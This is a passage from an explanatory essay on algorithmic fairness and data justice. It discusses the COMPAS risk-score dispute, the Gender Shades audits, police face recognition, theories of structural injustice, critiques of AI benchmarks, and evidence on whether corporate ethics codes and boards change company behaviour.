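Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and is now called equivant, replied that this was the wrong test. It compared how many Black and white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. In ProPublica's own figures, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants with higher scores did, so a higher score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says the company "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias.

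Both sides had measured real properties of COMPAS. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova's equation shows that when these rates differ and precision is roughly equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the two groups. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate at the same precision, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders.

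ProPublica also made a mistake with its data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year sample included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. This affects the base rates and precision but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its case.

Northpointe's fairness test gives a less favorable result when it is used to compare men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. A judge who interpreted a high score the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate risk assessment for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

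Which measure matters most depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the penalties differed by ten months, then given ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two months longer on average than their white counterparts. If a high score led to extra support instead, the same errors could benefit Black defendants. Both sides' calculations use arrests as labels, however, so both may be misleading if police catch Black and white offenders at different rates.

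### The comparison with human judgement

Defenders of algorithmic fairness can reasonably argue that a risk score should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, not with a perfect judge. Caseworkers also have a false positive rate, but their office has never calculated it. An agency can test a score on thousands of old cases before it affects anyone, and can change a cutoff in an afternoon. A manager who finds that caseworkers are suspicious of immigrants may need years to change their habits.

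Chouldechova cites a large literature finding that statistical instruments tend to predict better than professionals do, and warns against abandoning them because of negative headlines. Their accuracy can still be modest in absolute terms. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, COMPAS ranked their risk correctly 63.6 percent of the time, against the 50 percent expected by chance. In Northpointe's own study, the figure was 68 percent.

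Showing that a score treats groups more equally than people do requires comparing each group's error rates under both systems, in the same office and with outcomes that don't depend on who was under suspicion. Better average accuracy isn't enough. A biased score also affects every application, not just one caseworker's cases. Human bias is therefore a strong reason to test scores against people's decisions, but not to assume that the scores are fairer.

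### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known audit that led to a fix is *Gender Shades*. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Existing test collections had few dark-skinned women, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by sex and skin type and reported errors for each combination.

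The overall error rates, between 6.3 and 12.1 percent, didn't show most of the problem, which was that all three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions, IBM first. A follow-up audit in August 2018 used the same photographs.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
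|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which were not among the original targets. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4 and 22.5 percent. Nobody had tested these two in 2017, so their earlier rate of improvement is unknown, but the results fit the idea that public criticism speeds up repairs. The original targets also improved their overall accuracy, so in this case greater fairness did not reduce accuracy.

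IBM's test of its new version produced an error rate of only 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, but the test excluded every answer with a confidence score below 99 percent. IBM later built a more diverse collection of faces, but it used photographs from the website Flickr without the users' consent.

### Face recognition and the police

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms for a study published in 2019. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A false match may let a stranger unlock someone's phone. In a police search through many faces, NIST explained, it puts an innocent person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

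Accuracy has since improved greatly. The Federation of American Scientists puts the error rate in controlled conditions at about one in 1,000, and in some evaluations the rate has roughly halved every two years. Idemia, a large supplier, cut its errors on a NIST test with visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent between its 2025 and 2026 entries, according to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*.

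Face recognition errors still differ between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. Better cameras can help prevent such photographs. False match rates also differ between groups even in excellent photographs, partly because developers may have trained an algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Some users also run old software, which NIST's Patrick Grother lists as a risk in a presentation with results up to 2026.

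Police often run facial recognition searches on blurred images from security cameras. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after false matches had been documented in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, according to McConvey (2026) in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

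British police inspectors reported similar problems in November 2026. Some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, and the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A human check isn't always enough, because the software is often better than people at matching faces and tends to fail on images that people also find hard.

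Many civil liberties campaigners think that making face recognition more accurate would not solve the main problem. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not". A correct match can do harm, for example if police use it to identify people at a peaceful demonstration. Better software may also encourage more searches, and a force that halves its error rate but runs four times as many searches will get twice as many wrong matches.

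Accuracy also has no effect on whom officers choose to scan. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of those South Wales Police officers chose for smartphone face scans, but about 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), again from The Guardian. The 24 percent would be the same even if the software had identified everyone correctly. However, only 271 people were scanned, and a comparison with the population can't show how many scans were justified.

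The reply is that police already use these tools, and someone jailed because of a false match has an urgent interest in a lower error rate. Face recognition also has benefits. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The Federation of American Scientists recommends work on both the software and its use, including restrictions where the likely harm outweighs the benefit. An audit can also help people who want to stop a technology. Civil rights groups and Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they urged companies to keep face recognition away from the police. In June 2020, during mass protests against racism, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until there was a federal law. The protests were probably the more immediate cause, but campaigners already had the error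 rates to support their case.

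## The case for data justice

Campaigners who want police to stop using face recognition even if it is perfectly accurate need an account of harm that doesn't depend on error. Many data justice writers take such an account from the political philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser, who developed their ideas by writing about subjects such as housing and trade.

### A tenant whom nobody wronged

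In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, an invented single mother of two in an American city. Sandy has to move because a developer has bought her run-down building to turn it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat closer to work. An agent goes out of his way to help, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Sandy spends her savings on the down payment for a car, which widens her search, and after two months she finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord, like most in the area, requires a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

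Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice, a harm that comes to people through social processes in which many others take part, mostly by following accepted rules. Nobody in the story breaks the law or treats Sandy badly, and Young finds no personal failing on her part. Her situation isn't bad luck either, since anyone could have predicted that a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing would have too few decent, cheap flats. Professionals who want to live downtown give investors a reason to finance condominiums. Families who move to the suburbs for the schools help to improve those schools and leave some city neighbourhoods with less money. Earlier planners chose where to put the highways and rail lines, and their choices still limit where a person without a car can work.

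People usually assign responsibility by looking for whoever caused a harm, which Young calls the liability model. It assumes that the normal background is acceptable and that somebody departed from it. In Sandy's case the background is the problem, so Young adds a second kind of responsibility, which she calls political. Everyone who contributes to the process that produces the harm shares this responsibility, whether or not they did anything wrong, and they meet it by working with others to change the process. It concerns what people can change more than who is at fault. Victims share it too, and Young thinks they should often take the lead, because they have the most at stake and can see how a proposed remedy would affect them.

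Young still thinks that a landlord who discriminates deserves blame and punishment, and so does a bank that refuses mortgages to whole neighbourhoods. But blaming someone for a general shortage of housing tends to make people defensive, and it divides those who would have to cooperate on a remedy. The obvious objection is that political responsibility makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answers that how much a person should do depends on their connection to the process, their power over it, the privileges they get from it and their interest in changing it.

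A caseworker at the welfare office who falsifies a file is liable for the result. Nobody is liable in that way for twenty years of investigations concentrated in the same two districts, but the legislators who set the fraud target have far more power over that pattern than the caseworker does. A bias audit works rather like the liability model, because the auditor looks for a departure from an acceptable norm inside one system, and a clean result tends to clear the system's owner of blame.

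One weakness of Young's account is that a responsibility shared by thousands of people may move none of them to act. In the Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), the legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou argues that Young overlooked the law. A particular statute let the landlord evict a mother of two, and other rules determined how little support she would get. Mantouvalou's own example is Toni, a care worker whose agency gives her irregular hours and doesn't pay for travel between clients. Toni wants to leave agency work, but she'll lose her benefits unless she applies for every suitable job, including agency jobs. The legislature that wrote this rule could repeal it.

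Mantouvalou calls this "state-mediated" structural injustice. The idea makes structural claims easier to test, because a researcher can compare places with different eviction or benefit rules. It also helps a claimants' union identify whom to lobby.

### Redistribution, recognition and representation

The union would still have to say what exactly is unjust about the risk score. Fraser (2005), in *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World*, defines justice as parity of participation, meaning that social arrangements must let everyone take part in social life as peers. Three kinds of obstacle can prevent this:

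- People may lack the resources to deal with others as equals. The remedy is redistribution.
- Institutions may treat some people as worth less than others. The remedy is recognition.
- Political rules may deny some people a fair say. The remedy is representation, which Fraser added in this lecture after years of defending a theory with only the other two.

The office's score could involve all three. The office uses it to look for overpayments but not underpayments, and treats a request for help as grounds for suspicion. Claimants have no vote on the score. Solving one problem needn't solve the others, since the office could pay everyone in full and still treat them as suspects.

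Fraser also describes a deeper political wrong, misframing, in which a boundary excludes people from a dispute that affects them. Suppose the software company trains its product on this city's files and sells it to a welfare office abroad. Claimants there would be affected by the city's decision but have no standing to challenge it.

People may also disagree about the terms of the argument. Fraser, in *Abnormal Justice*, sketches a trade dispute in which unions in rich countries want to block imports made under weak safety and environmental standards. Workers' organisations in poorer countries call this protectionism. Meanwhile, a US company tells a North American trade panel that Canada's environmental and labour laws illegally restrain trade. The American panellist agrees, while the Canadian defends his country's right to govern itself. The Mexican panellist casts the deciding vote for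 the company, citing poor nations' right to development.

Some parties see lost income at stake, while others see a threat to democracy. They also disagree about whether the people who count are Canadians, North Americans or workers everywhere. The company trusts the panel to settle the matter, but protesters reject its authority. Fraser argues that disputes of this kind let people challenge injustices that the old assumptions hid, but leave them fewer agreed ways to test a claim or obtain a remedy.

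Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero find the same confusion in disputes about data. A complaint may concern who gets the data as a resource, what an organisation infers from it, or how people produced it and gave it meaning. The people making a decision may be in a different country from the people it affects. Technology companies have taken over some of the work of governing, and it's unclear whether governments, courts or software designers should settle the resulting claims.

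### Where the versions of data justice differ

Linnet Taylor came to the subject from development studies. Researchers there welcomed mobile phone data as a way to find and help poor people, while surveillance researchers warned about similar tracking in rich countries. Taylor tries to take both views seriously in three pillars of data justice: visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination. Each combines a freedom to do something with a freedom from something. People should be visible when it benefits them or when their obligations to society reasonably require it, but not merely because a company can make money from it. They should have more equal access to technology, but should also be able to do without it. In *Global Data Justice*, Taylor gives the example of a school that communicates only through WhatsApp or Facebook, so parents can't deal with a public service without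 giving data to a private company. People also need both protection from discrimination and the power to challenge it.

The pillars owe much to the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which judges people's well-being by what they are actually able to do and be, such as being healthy, educated or politically recognised. Under this approach, formal rights aren't enough. A claimant with a right to appeal against her risk score gains very little from it if she can't understand the letter about the score. Sen also thought that people should decide what matters through public reasoning. Taylor's research project therefore begins with fieldwork on what people in different countries want from data technologies, then moves to public debate about the results. The project's description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, treats the three pillars as dimensions of freedom.

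One of Taylor's examples is Aadhaar, India's biometric population database. Civil society groups complained that companies could demand access to the same records that people needed for welfare. In 2018 the Supreme Court found that linking biometric data to SIM cards gravely threatened privacy, liberty and autonomy. Taylor thinks the real issue was whether the state may legitimately make its citizens visible in this way, although people often have to bring such complaints under data protection law.

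Taylor's pillars mostly describe what a person should be free to do, while the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University starts from inequality between groups. In *Exploring data justice*, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2019) report on the lab's 2018 conference and introduce eight of its papers. For one of these, Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das interviewed people who depended on India's subsidised food programme after the government had brought Aadhaar into it. They identified new legal, informational and design-related injustices. Interviews can show how a system meant to make welfare more effective creates new problems, but not how common those problems are.

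Sora Park and Justine Humphry studied Nadia, a digital assistant that an Australian disability agency designed with help from users. They found that the agency's efforts at inclusion could still fail during implementation. Taking part in the design had given users no lasting control.

The Cardiff researchers also see social movements as the main source of change. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero argue that the burdens of surveillance fall overwhelmingly on poor and marginalised people, although many campaigners spoke after the Snowden leaks as if it threatened everyone alike. They want those people to define the problem, and they accept that the best solution may not involve data. A tenants' group might conclude that it needs rent control more than a fairer tenant-screening score. Some activists go further and want governments to stop paying for systems that profile people and spend the money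 on communities. In another conference paper, Dorothy Kidd found that maps Indigenous groups made of their land were effective when the groups tied them to long-term political organising.

Dencik and colleagues describe a disagreement within this approach. Some people think "data justice" is close to a contradiction in terms while power over data is so unequal, and would use the term only for criticism. Others keep it as an ideal to guide reform. Dencik has since called for collective mobilisation to "rescue" the concept.

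### Data about one person, used on another

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen gives a precise reason why individual consent can't govern data. In the Ideaspace interview *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions*, Viljoen imagines that Adam uploads a picture of his tattoo. The authorities use a program that identifies it as a gang tattoo, then detain Ben, who has the same one. Adam has a "vertical" relationship with the company that collected his picture, through its terms and conditions. He also has a "horizontal" relationship with Ben, because a fact about Adam's tattoo is equally a fact about Ben's. The picture was used against Ben even though he never agreed to its collection.

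Reformers often propose letting people own and sell their data, or strengthening their rights over it. Either change would give Adam more control without helping Ben. A review in Jotwell adds that Ben's interest would go unrepresented no matter who uploaded the picture.

Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) argues that the data economy normally works this way. Technology companies mainly want insights about populations, which they can get only by relating people to one another. The LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* makes the same point and concludes that society needs to govern data at the population level, ideally democratically. A welfare claimant who withdrew her own file would still get a score based on other people's files.

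Horizontal relationships can also be beneficial. Data about one patient may help doctors treat another, and letting each person veto the use of her data could prevent that. Viljoen therefore wants democratic control of data rather than simply less data collection.

The example of Ben proves a little less than it seems to. Data law may not help him, but he could probably still challenge his detention under criminal law. Democratic control wouldn't necessarily protect him either, since most voters don't have his tattoo and might be happy for police to look for it. A democratic system would also need individual rights, at least for people the majority distrusts. Neither objection weakens Viljoen's argument about consent, because neither gives Adam the authority to agree on Ben's behalf.

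### The six pillars

The Alan Turing Institute's project for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, was partly an attempt to correct earlier data justice research. Leslie and colleagues thought this research had focused too much on surveillance and the economics of data, and too little on colonial history and racism. European and English-speaking academics had also done most of the research. The project brought in twelve partner organisations, including AfroLeadership, Internet Bolivia and Open Data China, and drew on traditions such as Ubuntu, an African philosophy of understanding a person through their relationships with others.

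Leslie and colleagues hold that the meaning of data justice depends on context, so they offer six priorities instead of a definition:

- Power: examine who controls data and sets the agenda for its use, and organise to challenge them.
- Equity: ask whether an organisation should collect or use the data at all, before asking how to improve it.
- Access: share the benefits of data, along with the resources and skills that people need to use it.
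- Identity: challenge categories that misdescribe people or leave them out.
- Participation: give affected people equal standing in decisions, and accept refusal as a form of participation.
- Knowledge: take people's experience seriously as evidence, and question the automatic authority of experts.

The equity entry in the project's interim report bears most directly on bias audits. In it, Leslie and colleagues warn that an oppressive government or company could use a perfectly engineered system to make oppression worse. They also criticise statistics that describe marginalised groups only by "disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction, and difference". The welfare office's files describe claimants this way, recording what they got wrong but not what they need or do well.

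Priorities this broad are easy to dilute. *From Community Network to Community Data* (2025) uses the six pillars in a proposal for rural data cooperatives, which would let communities pool and manage their own data. It summarizes the knowledge pillar as teaching people data literacy. That is useful, but it treats residents' lack of training as the problem, which is nearly the reverse of questioning experts.

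Fraser's questions help to show where the four versions part.

| Version | What is unjust? | Whose claims need most attention? | How should people settle them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Lack of real freedom over visibility, technology and treatment | People anywhere, with particular concern for the poor | Fieldwork and public debate |
| Dencik and colleagues at Cardiff | Unequal burdens from data systems | Groups with a history of disadvantage | Social movements and coalitions |
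| Viljoen | Unequal relationships that data creates or deepens | Everyone an organisation uses the data on | Democratic institutions |
| Leslie and colleagues | Long-standing domination that data carries forward | Marginalised communities, especially outside the West | Participation on equal terms |

If the city held a fair referendum and voters approved the risk score, the result would carry considerable weight under Viljoen's approach, but the Cardiff researchers would probably ask how many of the voters had ever claimed benefits.

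### The argument against relying on codes and audits

Most supporters of any of these versions could accept the following argument:

1. Data systems go on causing serious harm after engineers have fixed the flaws in their design.
2. The causes of the remaining harm lie in institutions and unequal power.
3. Codes and bias audits take a system's purpose, its owner and its decision-maker as given.
4. Codes and bias audits therefore can't reach those causes.

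The claim that harm continues after a data system is repaired is empirical. Testing it requires fixing a system, checking that the fix worked and then measuring what happens to people. The Turing project's perfectly engineered system shows only that good engineering doesn't guarantee justice, which few engineers would deny. It can't show how often the problem occurs. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, goes further and calls "algorithmic reformism", the effort to make algorithms fairer and more transparent, largely unsuccessful. Balch cites many critics of reform but doesn't compare the harm before and after any particular reform.

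The claim about causes is also mostly empirical, but harder to establish. Ideally, a researcher would compare two offices that use the same software under different laws, or one office before and after a change in who controls it. Sandy and Toni are invented, so their cases can't settle the question, although the rules and markets around them are real. Comparing offices also can't establish whether the resulting inequality is unjust, because that is a moral question.

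The claim that codes and audits take purpose and ownership as given is too broad, since the Canadian and UK procedures let officials decide against a system. It is more defensible to say that the organisation that wants the system usually makes the decision. How often officials reject a system is also an empirical question.

Codes and audits can't address the institutional causes of harm on their own. A bias audit can't change who owns a system or what it is for, but people can use its results to campaign for those changes, as civil rights groups did with the error rates from *Gender Shades*.

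That makes them insufficient, but still useful. If the office has mixed up two people's files, correcting the mistake can restore a woman's benefits this month, whatever the legislature does about the fraud target next year. A union that refused to ask for the correction until power had been redistributed would leave her without benefits for the sake of its theory. Even Balch calls reform important, and borrows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's idea that people can change existing institutions, build alternatives at their edges or break with them, and that these strategies work better together.

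Some critics believe that codes and audits do active harm, for example by making a bad system look respectable. The argument above doesn't establish this, which would require evidence that a system survived or spread because it had passed a review. Balch suggests another way harm could occur, because standards for responsible machine learning are hard for poorer organisations to meet and large technology companies have helped to shape them. If so, some ethical standards may strengthen the companies that already have the most power.

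### Applications to AI development

Data justice writers have recently turned from the use of AI to the way people build it. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio adapted their earlier principles to AI research and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. Viljoen's argument suggests that consent has a limit, because every artist or writer could agree to the use of their work in a training dataset and the finished model could still harm people outside the dataset.

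In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) apply Young's work to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and scoring methods that developers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks have technical faults. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. In a study of 20 question-answering datasets, Kraft and two colleagues found several whose questions were disproportionately about men and Western places.

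Better questions could correct these faults, but the paper's main complaint is that a few wealthy institutions create the most influential benchmarks and so decide what counts as progress. It connects this to four of Young's five "faces of oppression". Researchers everywhere work to raise the scores, while large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products (exploitation). Those who lack computing power, or who work on languages that popular benchmarks don't cover, are left at the edge of the field (marginalisation). Others take part on terms they can't change (powerlessness). And a benchmark based on one culture's view of a good answer comes to look neutral (cultural imperialism). The paper suggests only an indirect connection to the fifth face, violence.

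Branford and Kraft also use the political theorist Maeve McKeown's distinction between three kinds of structural injustice. An injustice is "pure" if it results from people acting acceptably and nobody has the power to end it. It is "avoidable" if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and "deliberate" if they maintain it for their own gain. Branford and Kraft class benchmarking as an avoidable injustice. Most researchers mean well, but the largest companies benefit from the present system and could help to change it.

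One of their examples fits the liability model better, because the organizations responsible can be identified. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which produced it, disclosed the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The structural claim, by contrast, is that the harms of benchmarking would continue even if every company disclosed its funding and nobody cheated.

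The evidence that many benchmarks measure badly is stronger than the evidence that they oppress anyone. Young used "powerlessness" for people who take orders at work and get little respect outside it. She contrasted them with professionals, and Branford and Kraft admit that AI researchers look more like the professionals. The word is a much better fit for the poorly paid workers who label the test data. Branford and Kraft also don't test whether one company could change the system by itself. A lab that ignored the popular benchmarks might lose customers to its rivals, and an injustice that no company can end alone is less clearly "avoidable".

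Branford and Kraft want regulators to create places where the people affected can debate and contest how developers evaluate AI. They also want AI tested repeatedly for particular uses. Such tests would probably show better whether a model suits a given clinic or welfare office, but they would also make models harder to compare, and Branford and Kraft accept that science will always need some shared standards.

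## Whether ethics codes and audits change what organisations do

An ethics code can prevent harm only if somebody acts differently because of it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes its code, which it updated in 2018 for the first time since 1992, as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

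### An experiment with developers

Participants imagined that they had just joined an invented company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 situations, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted in an online forum, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers favoured situations that had divided people in a pilot study, because people don't need a code to make easy choices.

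The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 chose to write software that would cheat a test, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't have it.

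With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a change of ten or fifteen percentage points. They also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. The comparison group had heard about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder to be ethical. Defenders of codes say that a written rule helps an employee refuse an order, but the questionnaire didn't test that because no manager was giving participants orders.

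Research in other fields is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect, including the study of business students whose design they borrowed. This research suggests that codes sometimes influence decisions, but the one experiment that directly tested the ACM's claim for its own code did not support it.

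The researchers also asked students about news stories, and none of the nineteen who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. The researchers didn't choose which students knew about the scandal, so those who mentioned it may simply have been more careful people. Still, a memorable case could plausibly influence a programmer more than a list of principles does.

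Some Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers about the software but didn't take their concerns to the authorities, which left the response up to the company. They evidently knew something was wrong, so a clearer code would have told them little.

### What companies used ethics for

In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) tried to find out what technology companies wanted from ethics. Between 2014 and 2019 they observed firms and attended industry and policy events. They also drew on two research projects that included about 200 formal and informal interviews with people who used or managed large datasets. Finally, they interviewed a small group of people who lived or worked in Europe, including campaigners, company staff and a member of a corporate ethics committee.

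Some companies treated ethics as insurance against a public scandal, and others as a form of corporate social responsibility or a selling point. Norberto Andrade, a privacy and policy manager at Facebook, wanted product teams across the company to discuss ethical questions consistently, and said that ethics was becoming "an important platform for legal discussions". New ethics guidelines tended to appear when a company's reputation was suffering and regulation looked possible.

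Palantir, a data analytics company that has worked for police forces and US immigration authorities, set up a board of privacy scholars in 2012 and an internal team on privacy and civil liberties. Courtney Bowman, the team's co-director, told researchers that this work helped the company hire engineers who would otherwise have refused to join. Bowman insisted that the effort was genuine but, when asked whether the board or the team could veto a project, answered, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto."

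Palantir's published principles include privacy by design and keeping humans involved in decisions. A data protection officer would probably approve of both, but neither helps an employee decide whether the company should work for a particular police force. Facebook's ethics review of 2016 and 2017 had a similar gap. It excluded the company's labour practices, which included using low-paid workers in poorer countries to check posts for violence and sexual abuse.

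The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a dispute inside the European Commission's expert group on AI. The group had spent months working out "non-negotiable red lines", uses of AI that nobody should permit. Metzinger told the European Parliament in March 2019 that the industry members then insisted on removing both "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the document. He believed that companies encouraged ethical debate mainly to postpone enforceable law.

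This is the account of one member who lost the argument, and the industry members might describe it differently. Lawmakers did eventually draw red lines. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character). If companies hoped that a long debate about ethics would prevent binding limits, it at most delayed them.

Taylor and Dencik's fieldwork is good evidence of what staff and critics thought corporate ethics was for. It can't show how often an internal review improved a product, partly because companies have little reason to publicise the bad ideas they abandoned.

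### Whom the codes address

The wording of corporate codes also suggests that companies have customers in mind. *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (Washington and Kuo, 2020) compared five corporate codes with ten from professional and similar associations. The two sets were about the same length, but words such as "consumer", "customer" and "client" appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the association codes. Washington and Kuo object that "customers are not society", and argue that codes which promise to benefit society often turn out to describe duties to customers.

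A weakness of the count is that the data broker Acxiom used "consumer" more than any other organisation and may account for much of the difference. But the objection applies well to the welfare office. The software company's customer is the city, and the people it scores are not customers of anyone, so the company could keep every promise in a customer-centred code without asking what claimants need.

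Even actual users may have little influence. In a set of interviews with 30 community organisers, a campaigner against caste oppression described how Dalit activists, who come from the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, met Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, to discuss their safety on the platform. Dorsey was photographed with their poster against upper-caste patriarchy. After other users attacked the picture, Twitter's head of legal affairs apologised and said the company had failed to be impartial. The activists wanted protection from harassment, and they saw this neutrality as siding with the harassers.

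Washington and Kuo also found that the codes were vague about who should act. Some of the advice suited a consultant who can turn down a job, but many technologists work for an employer who has the final say. They preferred the Algorithmic Justice League's Safe Face Pledge, which named specific risks of face analysis and asked organisations, rather than individual engineers, to make the commitment.

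### Ethics washing

Ben Wagner, who later defended ethics in a paper with Delacroix, made one of the main arguments about ethics washing in a 2018 essay that described ethics as a possible "escape from regulation". A company that writes its own standards can meet them while breaking the law. Taylor and Dencik recount Wagner's example of Google DeepMind, which processed British patients' records without a legal basis while presenting itself as an ethical company.

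Luciano Floridi calls a related practice "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles suit what it already does. Having so many guidelines to choose from makes this easy. A company that collects data aggressively but explains its practices well can choose a code that stresses transparency and barely covers collection.

Ethics washing is hard to prove because the charge concerns motive. Mariarosaria Taddeo, Floridi's co-author, told Taylor and Dencik that companies will have to deal with ethics even if they don't do it out of goodwill. A company may start a review board to calm its critics and then find that the board gives good advice. A board's powers are easier to check than a company's motives, for example whether the board can see a product before launch, speak publicly without permission or stop a project, and whether the company can dissolve it.

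### When ethics conflicted with business

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019, soon after employees had protested against the company's work on AI for the Pentagon, and dissolved it about a week later, before it had reviewed anything. Google had wanted the council to include diverse views, but thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to agree on the members of such a body than of commercial pressure on its advice.

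DeepMind Health, a Google-owned company that worked with British hospitals, gave its reviewers much more freedom. They signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, saw its job largely as holding the company to account. The panel publicly questioned whether DeepMind Health could stop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from profiting from health data. In 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind Health and the panel ended, which the reviewers had no power to prevent. Taylor and Dencik suggest that the panel may have ended because it was effective.

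The best-known dispute between a company and its internal researchers involved Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and helped to lead Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research and didn't meet its standards for publication. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says that the company fired her. On either account, managers had the power to block a critical paper by the company's own ethics researchers.

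Several companies later cut their ethics staff. Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team in 2022. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company that autumn, and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023. Meta said that most of the staff would do similar work elsewhere, while Microsoft pointed to its separate Office of Responsible AI. The cuts show that these teams had no special protection, but they don't prove that Twitter or Microsoft singled out ethics, since both were also laying off thousands of other people.

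Google's employees had more success over the Pentagon contract. In 2018, after their protests, Google decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google removed those commitments. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Critics, including human rights groups, said the company had abandoned an important limit. Google's public commitments were specific and lasted almost seven years, but it could withdraw them without anyone else's consent.

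Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, is the clearest example of a company changing a product after an ethics review. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 most of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting, Axon announced the drones anyway. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

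In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition. Axon described the test as early research rather than a product launch. The ethics board's former chair, Barry Friedman, worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. The board's advice had kept Axon from deploying the feature for about six years, a substantial effect for a body that could only advise. Public bodies can stop projects too, as Amsterdam did with a welfare fraud model after an unusually thorough review.

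### New York makes audits compulsory

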